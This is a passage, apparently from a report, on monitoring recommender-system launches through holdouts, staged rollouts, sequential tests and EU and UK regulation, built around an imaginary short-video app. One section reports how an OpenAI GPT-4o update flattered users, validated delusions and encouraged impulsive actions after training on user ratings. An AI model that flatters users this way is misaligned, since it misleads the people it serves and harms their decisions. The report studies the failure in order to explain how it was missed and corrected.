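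Even a more accurate MOSS wouldn't be suitable for every harm, because it scores one recommendation at a time. If a viewer on the imaginary app likes quarrels, each further quarrel fits that interest and would probably score high. A check for harm from the accumulation of quarrels would have to score a whole evening's feed.

Other alarms respond to changes in the data rather than to single items. MOSS compares each run's average score with the previous 7 days, and warns staff if it has fallen by at least 1.5 points or if the alert rate has risen by 15 percentage points. To catch slower changes, it also compares the last 7 days with the last 30, with a threshold of 1 point or 10 percentage points. A sudden rise of 2 points also triggers an alarm, because in a stable system it is more likely to be a data fault than a real improvement. The cause may also be the monitoring model, which a supplier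 can update without notice.

These checks can still miss a slow enough decline. Suppose the average score falls by 0.04 points a day. The middle of the last 7 days is 11.5 days later than the middle of the last 30, so the gap between the two averages settles at 11.5 × 0.04 = 0.46 points. After two months, the score has fallen by 2.4 points without triggering either score alarm, though the alert rate might have triggered an alarm. Comparing each week with a fixed period before launch would catch this decline.

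The imaginary company might set alarms on the number of comments per video, the share of comments from new accounts, and the share of videos that end with a question. A jump in the share of videos ending with a question could be the first sign that creators are adapting, or it could be a harmless trend for quizzes, so somebody would have to watch the videos. Companies also can't investigate every alarm. Howard and colleagues report that a typical large platform monitors dozens or hundreds of metrics, and with that many, some alarms will go off by chance.

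### What a holdout measures

A company can measure the effect of the new comment weight by withholding only that change from its holdout. It can also withhold every update over some period, which engineers call a cumulative holdback, to measure the updates' combined effect.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a 60-day experiment that Netflix ran in early 2025 with about 8.56 million subscribers. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other got each improvement as Netflix released it. By the end, the improvements had raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles that people played by 1.2%. Recommendations had also become less concentrated on the most popular titles.

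The evidence on satisfaction was mixed. People gave 0.57% more positive ratings in total, but the share of titles they rated positively fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, suggest that the better recommendations led people to play some extra titles they liked less than their usual choices.

A cumulative holdback can't show which update helped, or whether one did harm that the others outweighed. Sigerson and colleagues list separating these effects as an open problem. Long experiments on a single change avoid this problem but are less common. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023), a study of the search feature in the Chinese app WeChat, found only two such experiments in the period it covered and attributed this to their high cost.

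Comparing groups for longer can reveal effects that outlast a temporary change, as it did in the sleep-reminder experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* argues that platforms should use such long-term, system-wide measures to judge even campaigns meant to serve the public.

### When the harm is rare

Suppose a serious harm strikes 1 user in 50,000 a month, and the heavier comment weight doubles the rate. On an app with 20 million users, that means 800 cases a month instead of 400. The company's chance of noticing depends mostly on how many people have the old version:

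| Comparison | Cases expected at the old rate | Cases expected at the new rate |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test for one month, 100,000 users per group | 2 | 4 |
| 1% holdout for one month (200,000 users) | 4 | 8 |
| 5% holdout for one month (1 million users) | 20 | 40 |
| 1% holdout for five months | 20 | 40 |

In the A/B test, there is about a 27% chance that the group with the new version has no more cases than the control group. A larger test would lower that chance, but few companies would run one to detect a harm this rare.

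After launch, almost everyone has the new version, so the company can estimate its rate well. The uncertainty comes from the holdout. If the change made no difference, a 1% holdout would have about 8 cases a month, but by chance it would have 4 or fewer about 10% of the time, so seeing 4 is weak evidence of harm. Under the same assumption, a 5% holdout would have about 40 cases a month, and the probability of 20 or fewer would be less than one in 2,000.

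A small holdout can make up for its size by running longer, as the last row shows, but by then the new weight has caused about 2,000 extra cases. The calculation also assumes that the company learns of every case. If it learns of only one in ten, the 5% holdout is back to 2 cases against 4.

If a company finds no cases of a harm among n people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. This *rule of three* holds because the probability that a harm with rate p affects none of n people is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. After a month with no cases among 100,000 users, the rate could be as high as 3 in 100,000, or 600 people a month on the imaginary app. To rule out a rate of 1 in 50,000, the company would need about 150,000 users without a case.

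Facebook has had to estimate the prevalence of violations so rare that a sample may contain none. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020) consider violations that make up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 of the items left after automated removal. On many days, reviewers labeled no items in the sample as violating. The researchers recommend reporting an upper bound on prevalence, which is more honest than reporting zero.

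### Twitter's chronological holdout

When Twitter, now X, introduced a personalised timeline in 2016, it left out a random 1% of its users worldwide. These users continued to get posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used this group to test whether the ranking favoured one side in politics. They compared the group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a random 4% of the other users.

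They counted how many people in each group saw posts by national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Amplification of 100% means that the personalised timeline doubled the chance that a person saw a party's posts. In every country except Germany, the ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one by a statistically significant margin. Amplification in Canada was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The researchers found no evidence that the ranking amplified the far left or far right more than moderate parties.

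But when they looked at politicians individually, amplification had no significant association with party. Both results can be true because politicians share audiences. Suppose each party has two politicians, who both reach the same 100 people on the chronological timeline, and personalisation doubles each politician's reach to 200. If one party's politicians now reach separate audiences while the other party's still share one, the first party reaches 400 people in total and the second only 200.

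Users in the holdout still saw posts that other users had found through the personalised timeline and shared, so the researchers expected the real effects to be larger than the ones they measured. Twitter had also kept changing the timeline's ranking, partly in response to what it learned from the holdout. The 2020 comparison therefore doesn't show the effect of the system that Twitter launched in 2016.

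Twitter acknowledged that the study showed what was happening but not why, and said it needed further analysis before it could decide what to change. The ranking might have favoured something about how right-wing parties posted, or how their followers reacted. A holdout can show that a system has an effect without showing which part of the system causes it.

Another design compares the two timelines for the same person at the same time. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier study of this kind, which found that Twitter's ranked timeline contained more emotional posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users didn't necessarily prefer these posts. This design avoids chance differences between groups of people, but it can't show how using one timeline for years affects someone.

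### The Knight-Georgetown proposal

Twitter published its results voluntarily, but most companies keep theirs private. A proposal by Moehring and colleagues, published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, would make holdouts compulsory. Platforms would have to run them continuously, with each lasting at least 12 months and a new group starting every year. They would also have to publish the combined results, and an independent auditor would check the experiment annually.

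Each group would keep the platform's design as it was at the start. The platform would compare how many people in each group were still active after 1, 6 and 12 months, survey them about good and bad experiences, and track measures of harm such as conflict or poor wellbeing. It wouldn't have to reveal what it had changed. Moehring and colleagues expect publishing the results to discourage changes that raise engagement this quarter but leave users worse off after a year.

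As an exception, the proposal would let platforms give everyone changes that are specifically meant to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as suicidal thoughts, and that don't increase engagement or revenue. This is humane, but the holdout then can't show whether those safety changes work.

The auditor is needed because a company can make its new version look good by neglecting the old one. If engineers stop retraining the holdout's models, its users get stale recommendations, and the current system seems to improve every month. The auditor would inspect both systems and check that the holdout's users resemble the rest of the audience.

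Under the proposal, platforms choose the size of the holdout, but it should be large enough to detect changes of a percentage point with confidence. Platforms should also include extra people from groups at higher risk, such as minors and the heaviest 1% or 0.1% of users. This can make rare harms much easier to detect. If all 400 monthly cases on the imaginary app occur among the heaviest 1% of users, the rate in that group is 1 in 500. With a holdout of 10,000 of them, the company would expect 20 cases against 40, the same as with a holdout of a million ordinary users. Including extra people from a group helps only if the company guesses correctly who is at risk.

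The direct loss of engagement should be small. At the rate of improvement that Netflix measured, keeping 1% of users on the old version for two months would reduce total viewing by about 0.004%. Maintaining the old version is probably the larger burden, since engineers have to keep its models and code working while the systems around them change. A small company might reasonably find 12 months of this too much.

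Withholding improvements also raises an ethical problem, particularly because most people in a holdout never learn that they are in one. When a company doesn't know which version is better for users, it isn't clearly wronging either group. With the heavier comment weight, the holdout group may be better off. This defence gets weaker as evidence accumulates. If the new version turns out to halve the number of teenagers who receive abuse, it is hard to justify keeping some teenagers on the old one until the year is over. The proposal's exception might not apply if the new version also raised engagement. Including extra teenagers makes the comparison more informative but exposes more of them to whichever version is worse.

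On balance, holdouts seem well justified on large platforms. They affect a small share of users, mostly by delaying minor improvements, and no other method provides comparably reliable evidence of many slow or rare effects. The ethical objection is a good reason to check the results during the year, not only at the end.

### How a holdout gets contaminated

A holdout's ranking formula can stay frozen, but its prediction models need new data to cover this month's videos. If the company retrains them on everyone's data, most of that data comes from people with the new version, so the old version can look too similar to the new one. Li and colleagues studied this kind of data sharing in A/B tests. If the company instead uses only the data from a 1% holdout, the models have too little training data, and the old version can look worse than it is.

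Some social features create another problem. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) considers features that work only if neither person is in the holdout. With a 5% holdout, everyone else can use such a feature with about 95% of their contacts on average, and with a 20% holdout, only about 80%. A bigger holdout makes rare harms easier to detect, but it also means the users it is compared with can use the feature with fewer of their contacts.

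Creators contaminate a holdout even if the company gets all the engineering right, because they make videos for the new ranking and people in the holdout see those videos too. Suppose that before launch, 100 of every 10,000 comments people read were hostile. Three months later, the figure is 112 for people with the new ranking and 108 for people in the holdout. The difference of 4 comes from having the new ranking. The increase of 8 that both groups share could come from creators who now provoke arguments, from an election, or from both.

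Comparing the groups therefore understates the effect if creators have adapted, while comparing before and after overstates it if the election contributed to the rise. Staff could look for the same rise where creators had less reason to adapt, such as in a country that hasn't yet had the launch, but no unaffected group will remain once every country has the new weight.

### Harms outside the measurements, and measures that stop working

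Every monitoring method depends on someone noticing the harm. A person whose feed slowly fills with quarrels may feel more irritable and never connect this with the app. A reviewer may see nothing wrong with any individual video. Howard and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with illegal content, where an evaluator needs a better detection method than the one the platform already uses to find what its moderation system missed.

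Many of the harms that matter most also happen away from the platform. Howard and colleagues say that outcomes such as poor mental health, child abuse and terrorism are arguably what an evaluation should ultimately measure. But these outcomes are hard to attribute to a recommender, partly because events such as terrorist attacks are so rare. They think the next best measure may be the share of harmful content in what users see. For more common outcomes, a company can ask people in and out of the holdout about their sleep or mood. But the company still won't learn much about people who don't use the app, such as the man filmed quarrelling over a parking space.

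A measure can also lose its meaning once managers judge teams by it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a team has to reduce the prevalence of hostile comments. At first, a group of users views 100,000 comments a day, 50 of them hostile, so the prevalence is 0.05%. Then another change doubles the group's views to 200,000 a day, 75 of them of hostile comments. Prevalence has fallen to 0.0375% and the team has met its goal, although people are reading 50% more hostile comments.

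Pinterest uses prevalence for team goals, and some features of its system make the measure harder to manipulate. Experts have to approve changes to the labelling instructions, the company keeps records that let staff audit any figure, and the labelling model is separate from the models that enforce the rules. These features would not prevent the problem with doubled views, so the team would also have to report the number of hostile comments that the average person reads.

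## Deciding when to limit or reverse a launch

Monitoring can show that a launch has gone wrong, but somebody then has to act. Before releasing the heavier comment weight, the company behind the imaginary app should decide how fast to release it, which results would lead it to stop the release, and who can give that order.

### A rollout for the heavier comment weight

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) gives an example of a staged rollout at Uber in which 1% of users get a new feature on the first day, 5% on the second, then 20%, 50% and finally everyone. Until the last day, a control group of the same size keeps the old version. Software compares the groups continuously and alerts the developers if a measure gets significantly worse. Either the developers or the software can then switch the feature off.

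Launching to a small share of users first limits the damage a fault can do. On the imaginary app, a fault that hurts one user in a thousand hurts only 200 people at the 1% stage.

In *Safe Velocity*, Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019) describe a slower staged rollout at Microsoft, which starts with employees, continues with outside volunteers and ends with the general public. Each group of employees has the new version for up to a week, and each later group has it for at least two to four weeks. Of the Office rollouts they examined at the employee stages, 35% significantly changed a guardrail metric such as the crash rate, usually within three days. About 30% of rollouts at the later stages also did. The employee stages can miss changes because small groups reveal only large ones, and employees of one company tend to use its software in similar ways.

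One-day stages may be long enough to find crashes, but not to find out what creators will do. The cook's insulting question gains views only once about 17% of the audience has the new weight. On Uber's schedule, the app would pass that point on the third day and reach everybody on the fifth, probably before the cook had edited another lesson. A better plan would wait longest at the larger stages:

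| Who gets the new weight | Minimum wait | What staff check before going on |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1 week | Crashes, and whether the app uses the right formula |
| 1% of users | 2 weeks | Crashes, and large rises in abuse |
| 5% | 4 weeks | Share of viewers who get more than 20 quarrels in 100 videos |
| 20% | 3 months | Hostile comments by language, views of tutorials and music, and what creators upload |
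| 50% | 3 months | The same measures again |
| 95%, with a 5% holdout | No end date | Everything in the monitoring plan |

The stopping thresholds are the ones the company chose before testing, such as a rise of more than 5% in hostile comments in any language. The early stages are too small to check that one. Xia and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the number of users each group needs:

n = 16 × (s ÷ m)² ÷ d²

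Here m is the measure's average, s its standard deviation, and d the smallest relative change the test should detect 80% of the time. Suppose a tenth of users speak Portuguese, and the number of hostile comments they read has a standard deviation six times its average. At the 1% stage, 20,000 Portuguese speakers have the new weight, and staff could reliably detect only a rise of about 17% or more. The smallest rise they could reliably detect falls to about 8% at the 5% stage and about 4% at the 20% stage. Zhao and colleagues warn that if no alarm goes off, the feature may be harmless or the sample may be too small to detect harm.

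Staff could also use the data to set the size of the next stage. Suppose the 1% stage suggests that abuse drives away an extra 0.1% of users, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, and the company accepts a 10% risk of losing more than 1,000 people this way. The true figure has a 10% chance of being above 0.1 + 1.28 × 0.2 = 0.36%, so the new weight could go to about 280,000 users. If more data cut the standard error to 0.05 points, the limit would rise to about 610,000. Zhao and colleagues tested a similar method on real data with an artificial fault added. It found the fault after 44 hours on average, compared with 58 for a fixed schedule. They still recommend starting with a fixed schedule, which is easier to set up and more transparent.

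The company also has to decide who can stop the rollout. Microsoft's system can shut one down automatically when a key metric gets dramatically worse. On the imaginary app, the monitoring software, the engineer on duty and the staff who handle abuse should each be able to pause the rollout without asking the managers who want the new weight. Somebody who doesn't gain from the launch should have to agree before the rollout restarts. Similarly, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, says that an independent committee should ideally review results as they accumulate.

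### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

Even if the new weight has no effect, the measured difference between the groups varies by chance as data come in. An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if staff use it once. If they check every day and stop at the first significant result, which statisticians call peeking, each additional check increases the overall chance of a false alarm.

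Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how much peeking matters, and how strict each look has to be to keep the total risk at 5%:

| Looks at the data | Risk of a false alarm if each look uses the 5% level | Level each look needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Ten separate experiments would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Checking one experiment ten times carries a lower chance because each check reuses the earlier data. With unlimited checks, a false alarm is certain.

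Sequential tests allow for repeated looks at the data. In a group sequential test, staff plan those looks in advance. Pocock's test is an example, and it uses stricter significance levels. He applied it to a lymphoma trial with five looks. The last result passed the ordinary 5% level but not the stricter 1.58% level, so he called it "interesting but inconclusive".

Other sequential tests let staff check the results at any time. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) developed this approach for A/B tests. Uber's version tracks the probability of the data if the change has an effect, divided by their probability if it has none. When there is no effect, this ratio's expected value stays at 1 however long the test runs, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

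Always-valid tests let staff check results at any time, but this makes real effects harder to detect. In simulations for Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, with 14 checks of the results, always-valid tests found a real effect about 70% of the time. Group sequential tests found it at least 90% of the time if staff had correctly predicted the number of users. But when a group sequential test ran to twice its planned size, its false alarm rate rose from 5% to 7% or 8%. Some commercial tools use Bayesian statistics, and their sellers say this removes the need to correct for repeated checks. According to Spotify, the usual default settings produce as many false alarms as repeatedly checking an ordinary test without correction.

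Correcting for the number of times staff check the results isn't enough if they treat each day's data as independent. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, explain that on Meta's platforms the same people contribute data day after day. If any two days' results have a correlation of 0.5, two weeks of data are only about as informative as two independent days.

*Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation* (2025) compares three launch rules on 345 real experiments. Checking results repeatedly without correction would have led to 78 launches, 50 of which had no significant effect by the planned end of the test. An always-valid test would have led to 32 launches, 17 of which had either no significant effect or a harmful one. The paper's own method, which predicts whether a test will succeed if it runs to the end, would have led to 26 launches, 8 of which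 had no significant effect.

Checking results at planned points during an experiment also saves time. On about 2,000 experiments at Meta, Perini and colleagues' method cut the average length from 14 days to 8. But a shorter experiment can miss slow effects. A change in ranking can take a month to reach half of its effect on how many people use an app. It therefore makes sense to let staff stop an experiment early because of harm, but not to let them launch early because of good results.

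A false alarm about harm may delay the company by a few days, while a missed harm hurts users, so the company could reasonably accept a false alarm rate above the usual 5%. The rate can't go too high, though, because staff soon learn to ignore alarms that are usually false.

An alarm based on an average can also miss harm to the people most at risk. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, note that a new version of Netflix's software could make the longest delays before a film starts more common without changing the average delay. Their sequential test therefore compares the full distribution of delays between the old and new versions.

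### What reversal restores

If an alarm turns out to be real, the company doesn't always have to withdraw the whole change. Xia and colleagues describe a new default view in Microsoft's Word app for Android that made documents easier to edit on a phone. Most volunteers who sent feedback liked it, but engagement fell among the roughly 70% of users who only read documents. Microsoft then released a milder version that used the new view only for documents a person had last closed in that view. The imaginary company could similarly keep the heavier weight only for comments between people who follow each other.

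If it reverses the launch completely, it can restore the old formula in minutes, but the old feed may not come back. At a comment weight of 4, the cooking lesson originally scored 0.84 and the quarrel 0.80. Suppose viewers got into the habit of arguing while the new weight was live, and the probability that this viewer comments on the quarrel rose from 0.05 to 0.07. The quarrel now scores

0.50 + 2 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.07 = 0.88

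and still ranks first under the old formula.

Because of the feedback loop, the prediction models may also have learned from the withdrawn version. Suppose the app trains its models on the last 90 days of data, and the new weight was live for 30 days. On the day of the reversal, a third of the training data comes from the withdrawn version. That share stays the same for 60 days, then falls gradually and reaches zero on day 90.

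Staff can avoid some of this by saving a copy of the models before launch, or by leaving the affected month out of the training data. Either way, the models are trained on less data about recent videos. Videos that creators made for the new ranking also stay in the catalogue, and some creators will keep making them until they notice that the rewards have changed.

*Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems* (Zeng, Yeung and colleagues, 2015) found in a theoretical model that such a system can show hysteresis, meaning that its state depends on its history as well as its current settings. There is less evidence from real platforms, but in the sleep-reminder experiment, late-night use was still higher eight weeks after the campaign ended.

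Reversing a launch also does not undo the harm to people who have already lost sleep or read many insults. If the company knows who they are, it can apologise and offer help.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. A chatbot isn't a recommender system, but the case is useful here because OpenAI documented how its checks missed the sycophancy. The main source is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

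The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

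OpenAI's offline tests of the new model "generally looked good", and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test before launch measured it. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

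The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Users soon reported that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

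More A/B testing with the same measures would probably not have helped, because relying on users' approval was part of the problem. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its written guidelines already included a rule against sycophancy in its models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted. OpenAI could therefore have fixed this blind spot by testing for sycophancy before launch.

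A slower rollout could still have reduced the harm. One per cent of ChatGPT's users was 5 million people, probably enough to produce many complaints while the other 99% kept the old model.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and let volunteers try some updates first. The account doesn't show how well these promised changes worked, and it gives no figures for the tests or the harm.

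Rolling back a chatbot may be easier than rolling back a feed. OpenAI could return to an earlier model that was already trained, whereas a recommender that keeps retraining learns from what users did while the new version was live. But rolling back the chatbot couldn't undo any decisions people had made based on its advice.

### Checking before launch or afterwards

One reason to put most of the effort into testing is that it can prevent harm, while monitoring detects harm only after it appears. Testing also makes it easier to judge a company by its conduct instead of its luck. But some conditions can't be known before launch, such as what creators will do or whether an election will make people angrier, and this is a reason to rely more on monitoring.

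Gillis and colleagues distinguish the stage a rule applies to from the time when someone checks compliance. For example, a rule about how a company tests a finished model applies before deployment, but a regulator can check compliance then or a year later.

They illustrate the difference with a lender that can use a risky or a conservative rule for granting loans. The regulator prefers the risky rule in good times, because more people get credit, and the conservative one in bad times, because borrowers can't repay. The lender's data give some warning. A quarter of the time they show that bad times are certain, and otherwise there is a two-in-three chance of good times. With invented payoffs, the regulator's average results are:

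| What the regulator does | Average result for the regulator |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Bans the risky rule | 2 |
| Heavily punishes every bad outcome | 2 |
| Checks before deployment whether the lender's choice fitted its data | 2.75 minus the cost of a check |
| Makes the same check only after a bad outcome | 2.75 minus a quarter of the cost |

Punishing every bad outcome doesn't help because the lender then avoids risk even when its data look good. A milder penalty would have worked in this example but might fail in a slightly different one. The last approach works best because the lender knows a bad outcome will lead to a check, so it chooses properly from the start and the regulator rarely has to pay for one.

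The same approach could work for the heavier comment weight. Suppose hostile comments rise by 8% after launch, just as an election campaign begins. The rise alone doesn't show that staff were careless. If they recorded their predictions, thresholds and test results before launch, a reviewer can see whether they tested in Portuguese and whether they ignored a warning.

But a late check depends on somebody noticing the bad outcome. If the app can't detect hostile comments in Portuguese, nobody will notice an increase in them, and the review will never start. The threat of a review also has little effect on a company that has overlooked a harm. Late checks can therefore save effort on known harms, but they are a poor substitute for looking for unknown ones.

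### Are the users test subjects?

People will react to a launch in ways that no test predicted, whether or not anyone measures the reactions. One objection to relying on monitoring is that it makes the public test subjects. Most users never agreed to try the heavier comment weight, and if it increases abuse, they suffer while the company learns. But refusing to monitor would leave them just as exposed without the company learning anything.

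The reply is right that some reactions can't occur before launch, because no test environment contains creators competing for a real audience. Lindon and colleagues think that building a test environment identical to the live one is "perhaps impossible", even for catching ordinary software faults. That is a reason to measure what happens after a launch, but it doesn't justify launching. The company could also keep the old weight, or try the new one in a single region.

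The objection is strongest when the company could have found the problem earlier. Hiring a few Portuguese speakers to test the detector costs little, and if the company skips this to save money, Portuguese-speaking users endure months of abuse.

Asking for volunteers, as Microsoft does, partly answers the objection, because the first people exposed to the change have agreed to it. However, volunteers don't represent teenagers or the heaviest users, and they can't consent for the man filmed quarrelling over a parking space. At some point the company has to expose people who haven't agreed. It should at least tell them about the change, give them a way to report problems, and be ready to reverse it.

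### Which harms call for restraint

The number of people a launch harms before the company reverses it is roughly

extra cases per day × (days to notice + days to reverse)

Suppose a bug hides the comments of 10,000 people a day. If staff notice it within a day and take another day to fix it, the bug affects about 20,000 people, and staff can restore all their comments. For a bug like this, it is reasonable to release the feature and monitor it, because extra testing might delay a useful feature for weeks to prevent a small and temporary nuisance.

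A 1% holdout might need five months to reveal the rare, serious harm. In that time the heavier weight, which adds only about 13 cases a day, would cause about 2,000. If the harm is self-injury, reversing the launch cannot undo it. The company should test for a harm like this before launch, even if the test is expensive, and hold back the launch on weaker evidence than it would need for a bug. The same applies to harms that fall mainly on children, who are less able to recognise them or to leave.

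The hardest harms to deal with are serious, slow to reverse and invisible until creators adapt. If political parties respond to a new ranking by attacking one another more, a small test will miss the change, and the parties may not stop when the old ranking returns. When a new ranking carries this kind of risk, the company should start with a regional launch. If even a regional launch could do serious damage, for example just before an election, the company should keep the old ranking until the danger has passed.

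Giving comments more weight carries each kind of risk. The company should fix its Portuguese detector and check for feeds full of arguments before any user gets the new weight. It can learn how creators respond only by releasing the change, so it should do that slowly and keep the old models ready to restore.

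## Checking a platform's assessment from outside

In all the checks described so far, the company that wants to launch chooses the harms, runs the tests and decides what counts as a bad result. A regulator, auditor or academic who wants to judge that work has to rely mostly on records the company made.

### What an outsider needs to see

Suppose the managers of the imaginary short-video app send a regulator one A/B test, in which the heavier comment weight caused no significant rise in hostile comments. The regulator can't conclude much from it without several other records:

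| Record | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|
| Dated list of risks | Whether staff thought of abuse in Portuguese before the launch |
| Test designs | Whether the test was large and long enough to detect a 5% rise |
| Results of every test | Whether the company ran several tests and sent only the best one |
| Launch decisions | Whether managers kept to their own thresholds, and who overruled a warning |
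| Later measurements | Whether hostile comments rose once creators had adapted |

The third row matters more than it may seem to. Suppose the new weight increases abuse, and the company runs five independent tests, each with an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The chance that at least one test finds nothing is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A regulator who sees only a test that found nothing will be misled, even if every number in it is correct.

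The Integrity Institute told the British regulator Ofcom that platform governance includes which metrics a company uses to measure success, how it tests its systems, and how it weighs values such as safety and growth. Outsiders will struggle to reconstruct how a company weighed these values unless somebody wrote it down at the time.

An outsider also has to know what else the company changed during a test. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) discusses "independence by permission", in which academics propose hypotheses and the platform tests them. It cites an independent analysis that found that research Meta carried out with two dozen prominent academics had made Meta's platforms look more effective than they were. The experiments took place around the 2020 American election, when Meta had temporarily changed its ranking to limit misinformation,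 so the "ordinary" feed in the comparison was not the one people usually had.

### The duties in EU law

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission shares enforcement with national authorities called Digital Services Coordinators, which work together in the European Board for Digital Services. Four of the Act's articles are most relevant to checking a platform's assessment from outside.

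Article 34 requires these companies to assess "systemic risks" from the design, functioning or use of their services, including their algorithms. They must do this at least once a year and before deploying "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, minors and public wellbeing. According to PPC Land's *Systemic risk*, companies must also keep the supporting documents for three years and consider regional and linguistic differences. An assessment of the imaginary app that ignored Portuguese would therefore be hard to defend.

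Article 35 requires a company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. The company has to consider how these measures affect fundamental rights, since removing too much lawful speech is itself a harm. The measures listed in the article include testing and adapting recommender systems.

Article 37 requires a yearly audit by an independent firm, at the platform's expense. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive one with comments, or a negative one. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't.

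Article 40 gives regulators and researchers access to data. Under its text, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the Commission or the coordinator in the platform's home country can also demand an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tested it. A regulator can therefore ask for most of the records in the table, even if the public can't.

Whether a company has to assess a change to its recommender before launch depends largely on the words "critical impact". A platform that runs 10,000 experiments a year starts about 27 a day, too many for a formal risk assessment of each. But the Act doesn't define "critical impact". Doubling the weight of a comment adds no new button or page, so a company could argue that it isn't a new functionality. Yet Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking was mostly a change of weights, and publishers and political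 parties in several countries said it had changed what they posted. A company could also make 50 small changes that together have a large effect, even if none seems critical alone.

### TikTok Lite

The first serious dispute about assessment before launch concerned the rewards programme in TikTok Lite, a smaller version of TikTok's app that the company released in France and Spain in April 2024. Users could earn points by watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers.

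The Commission said that TikTok should have assessed the programme's risks before launching it, particularly the risk of addiction among children. On 17 April it gave TikTok 24 hours to provide the assessment, and TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok replied that under-18s couldn't use the rewards and that it limited how much viewing could earn points each day, but it suspended the programme two days later. On 5 August the Commission made TikTok's commitments legally binding. TikTok had to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and could not launch another to get around the withdrawal.

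The case lasted 105 days, and the rewards stopped two days after it opened, which is fast for a regulator. However, the Commission closed it without a fine or a finding that TikTok had broken the law, so it did not settle what a sufficient assessment would have contained or where the threshold for "critical impact" lies. It also produced no measurement of whether the rewards were addictive. The heavier comment weight would be a harder case than a programme that pays people to watch, because the programme's incentive is obvious from its description, while a regulator might not even hear about the weight.

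### How researchers get data

Researchers have two routes to platforms' data under Article 40, as Ireland's media regulator explains in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. They can apply directly to a platform for data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts. For data that isn't public, they need official approval, which they have been able to seek since a further set of EU rules took effect in autumn 2025. The process works roughly like this:

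1. A researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, describing the systemic risk or safeguard to be studied and the data needed.
2. The coordinator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure.
3. If the application succeeds, the coordinator in the platform's home country sends the platform a reasoned request.
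4. The platform provides access, or asks within 15 days for a change to the request because it doesn't have the data or because access would endanger security or trade secrets. It then has to propose an alternative.
5. The researcher publishes the results free of charge.

Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes Digital Services Coordinators as intermediaries between researchers and platforms. Ireland's coordinator has an especially large role because Meta, TikTok, YouTube and X have their European headquarters there.

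The second route could fill a gap left by scripted accounts and volunteers. With data on who got which version of a recommender, a researcher could repeat the company's comparison and break it down by language. But the law grants access only for research on systemic risks in the EU. Researchers also have to know what to ask for, and one who has never heard of the experiment with the comment weight can't easily request its results.

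In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### The British code

Britain's Online Safety Act also requires risk assessments. Companies must update them before any significant change to a service's design or operation, according to an Ofcom reminder quoted by the law firm Wiggin. Unlike the EU, Britain has official advice on what to measure during an A/B test.

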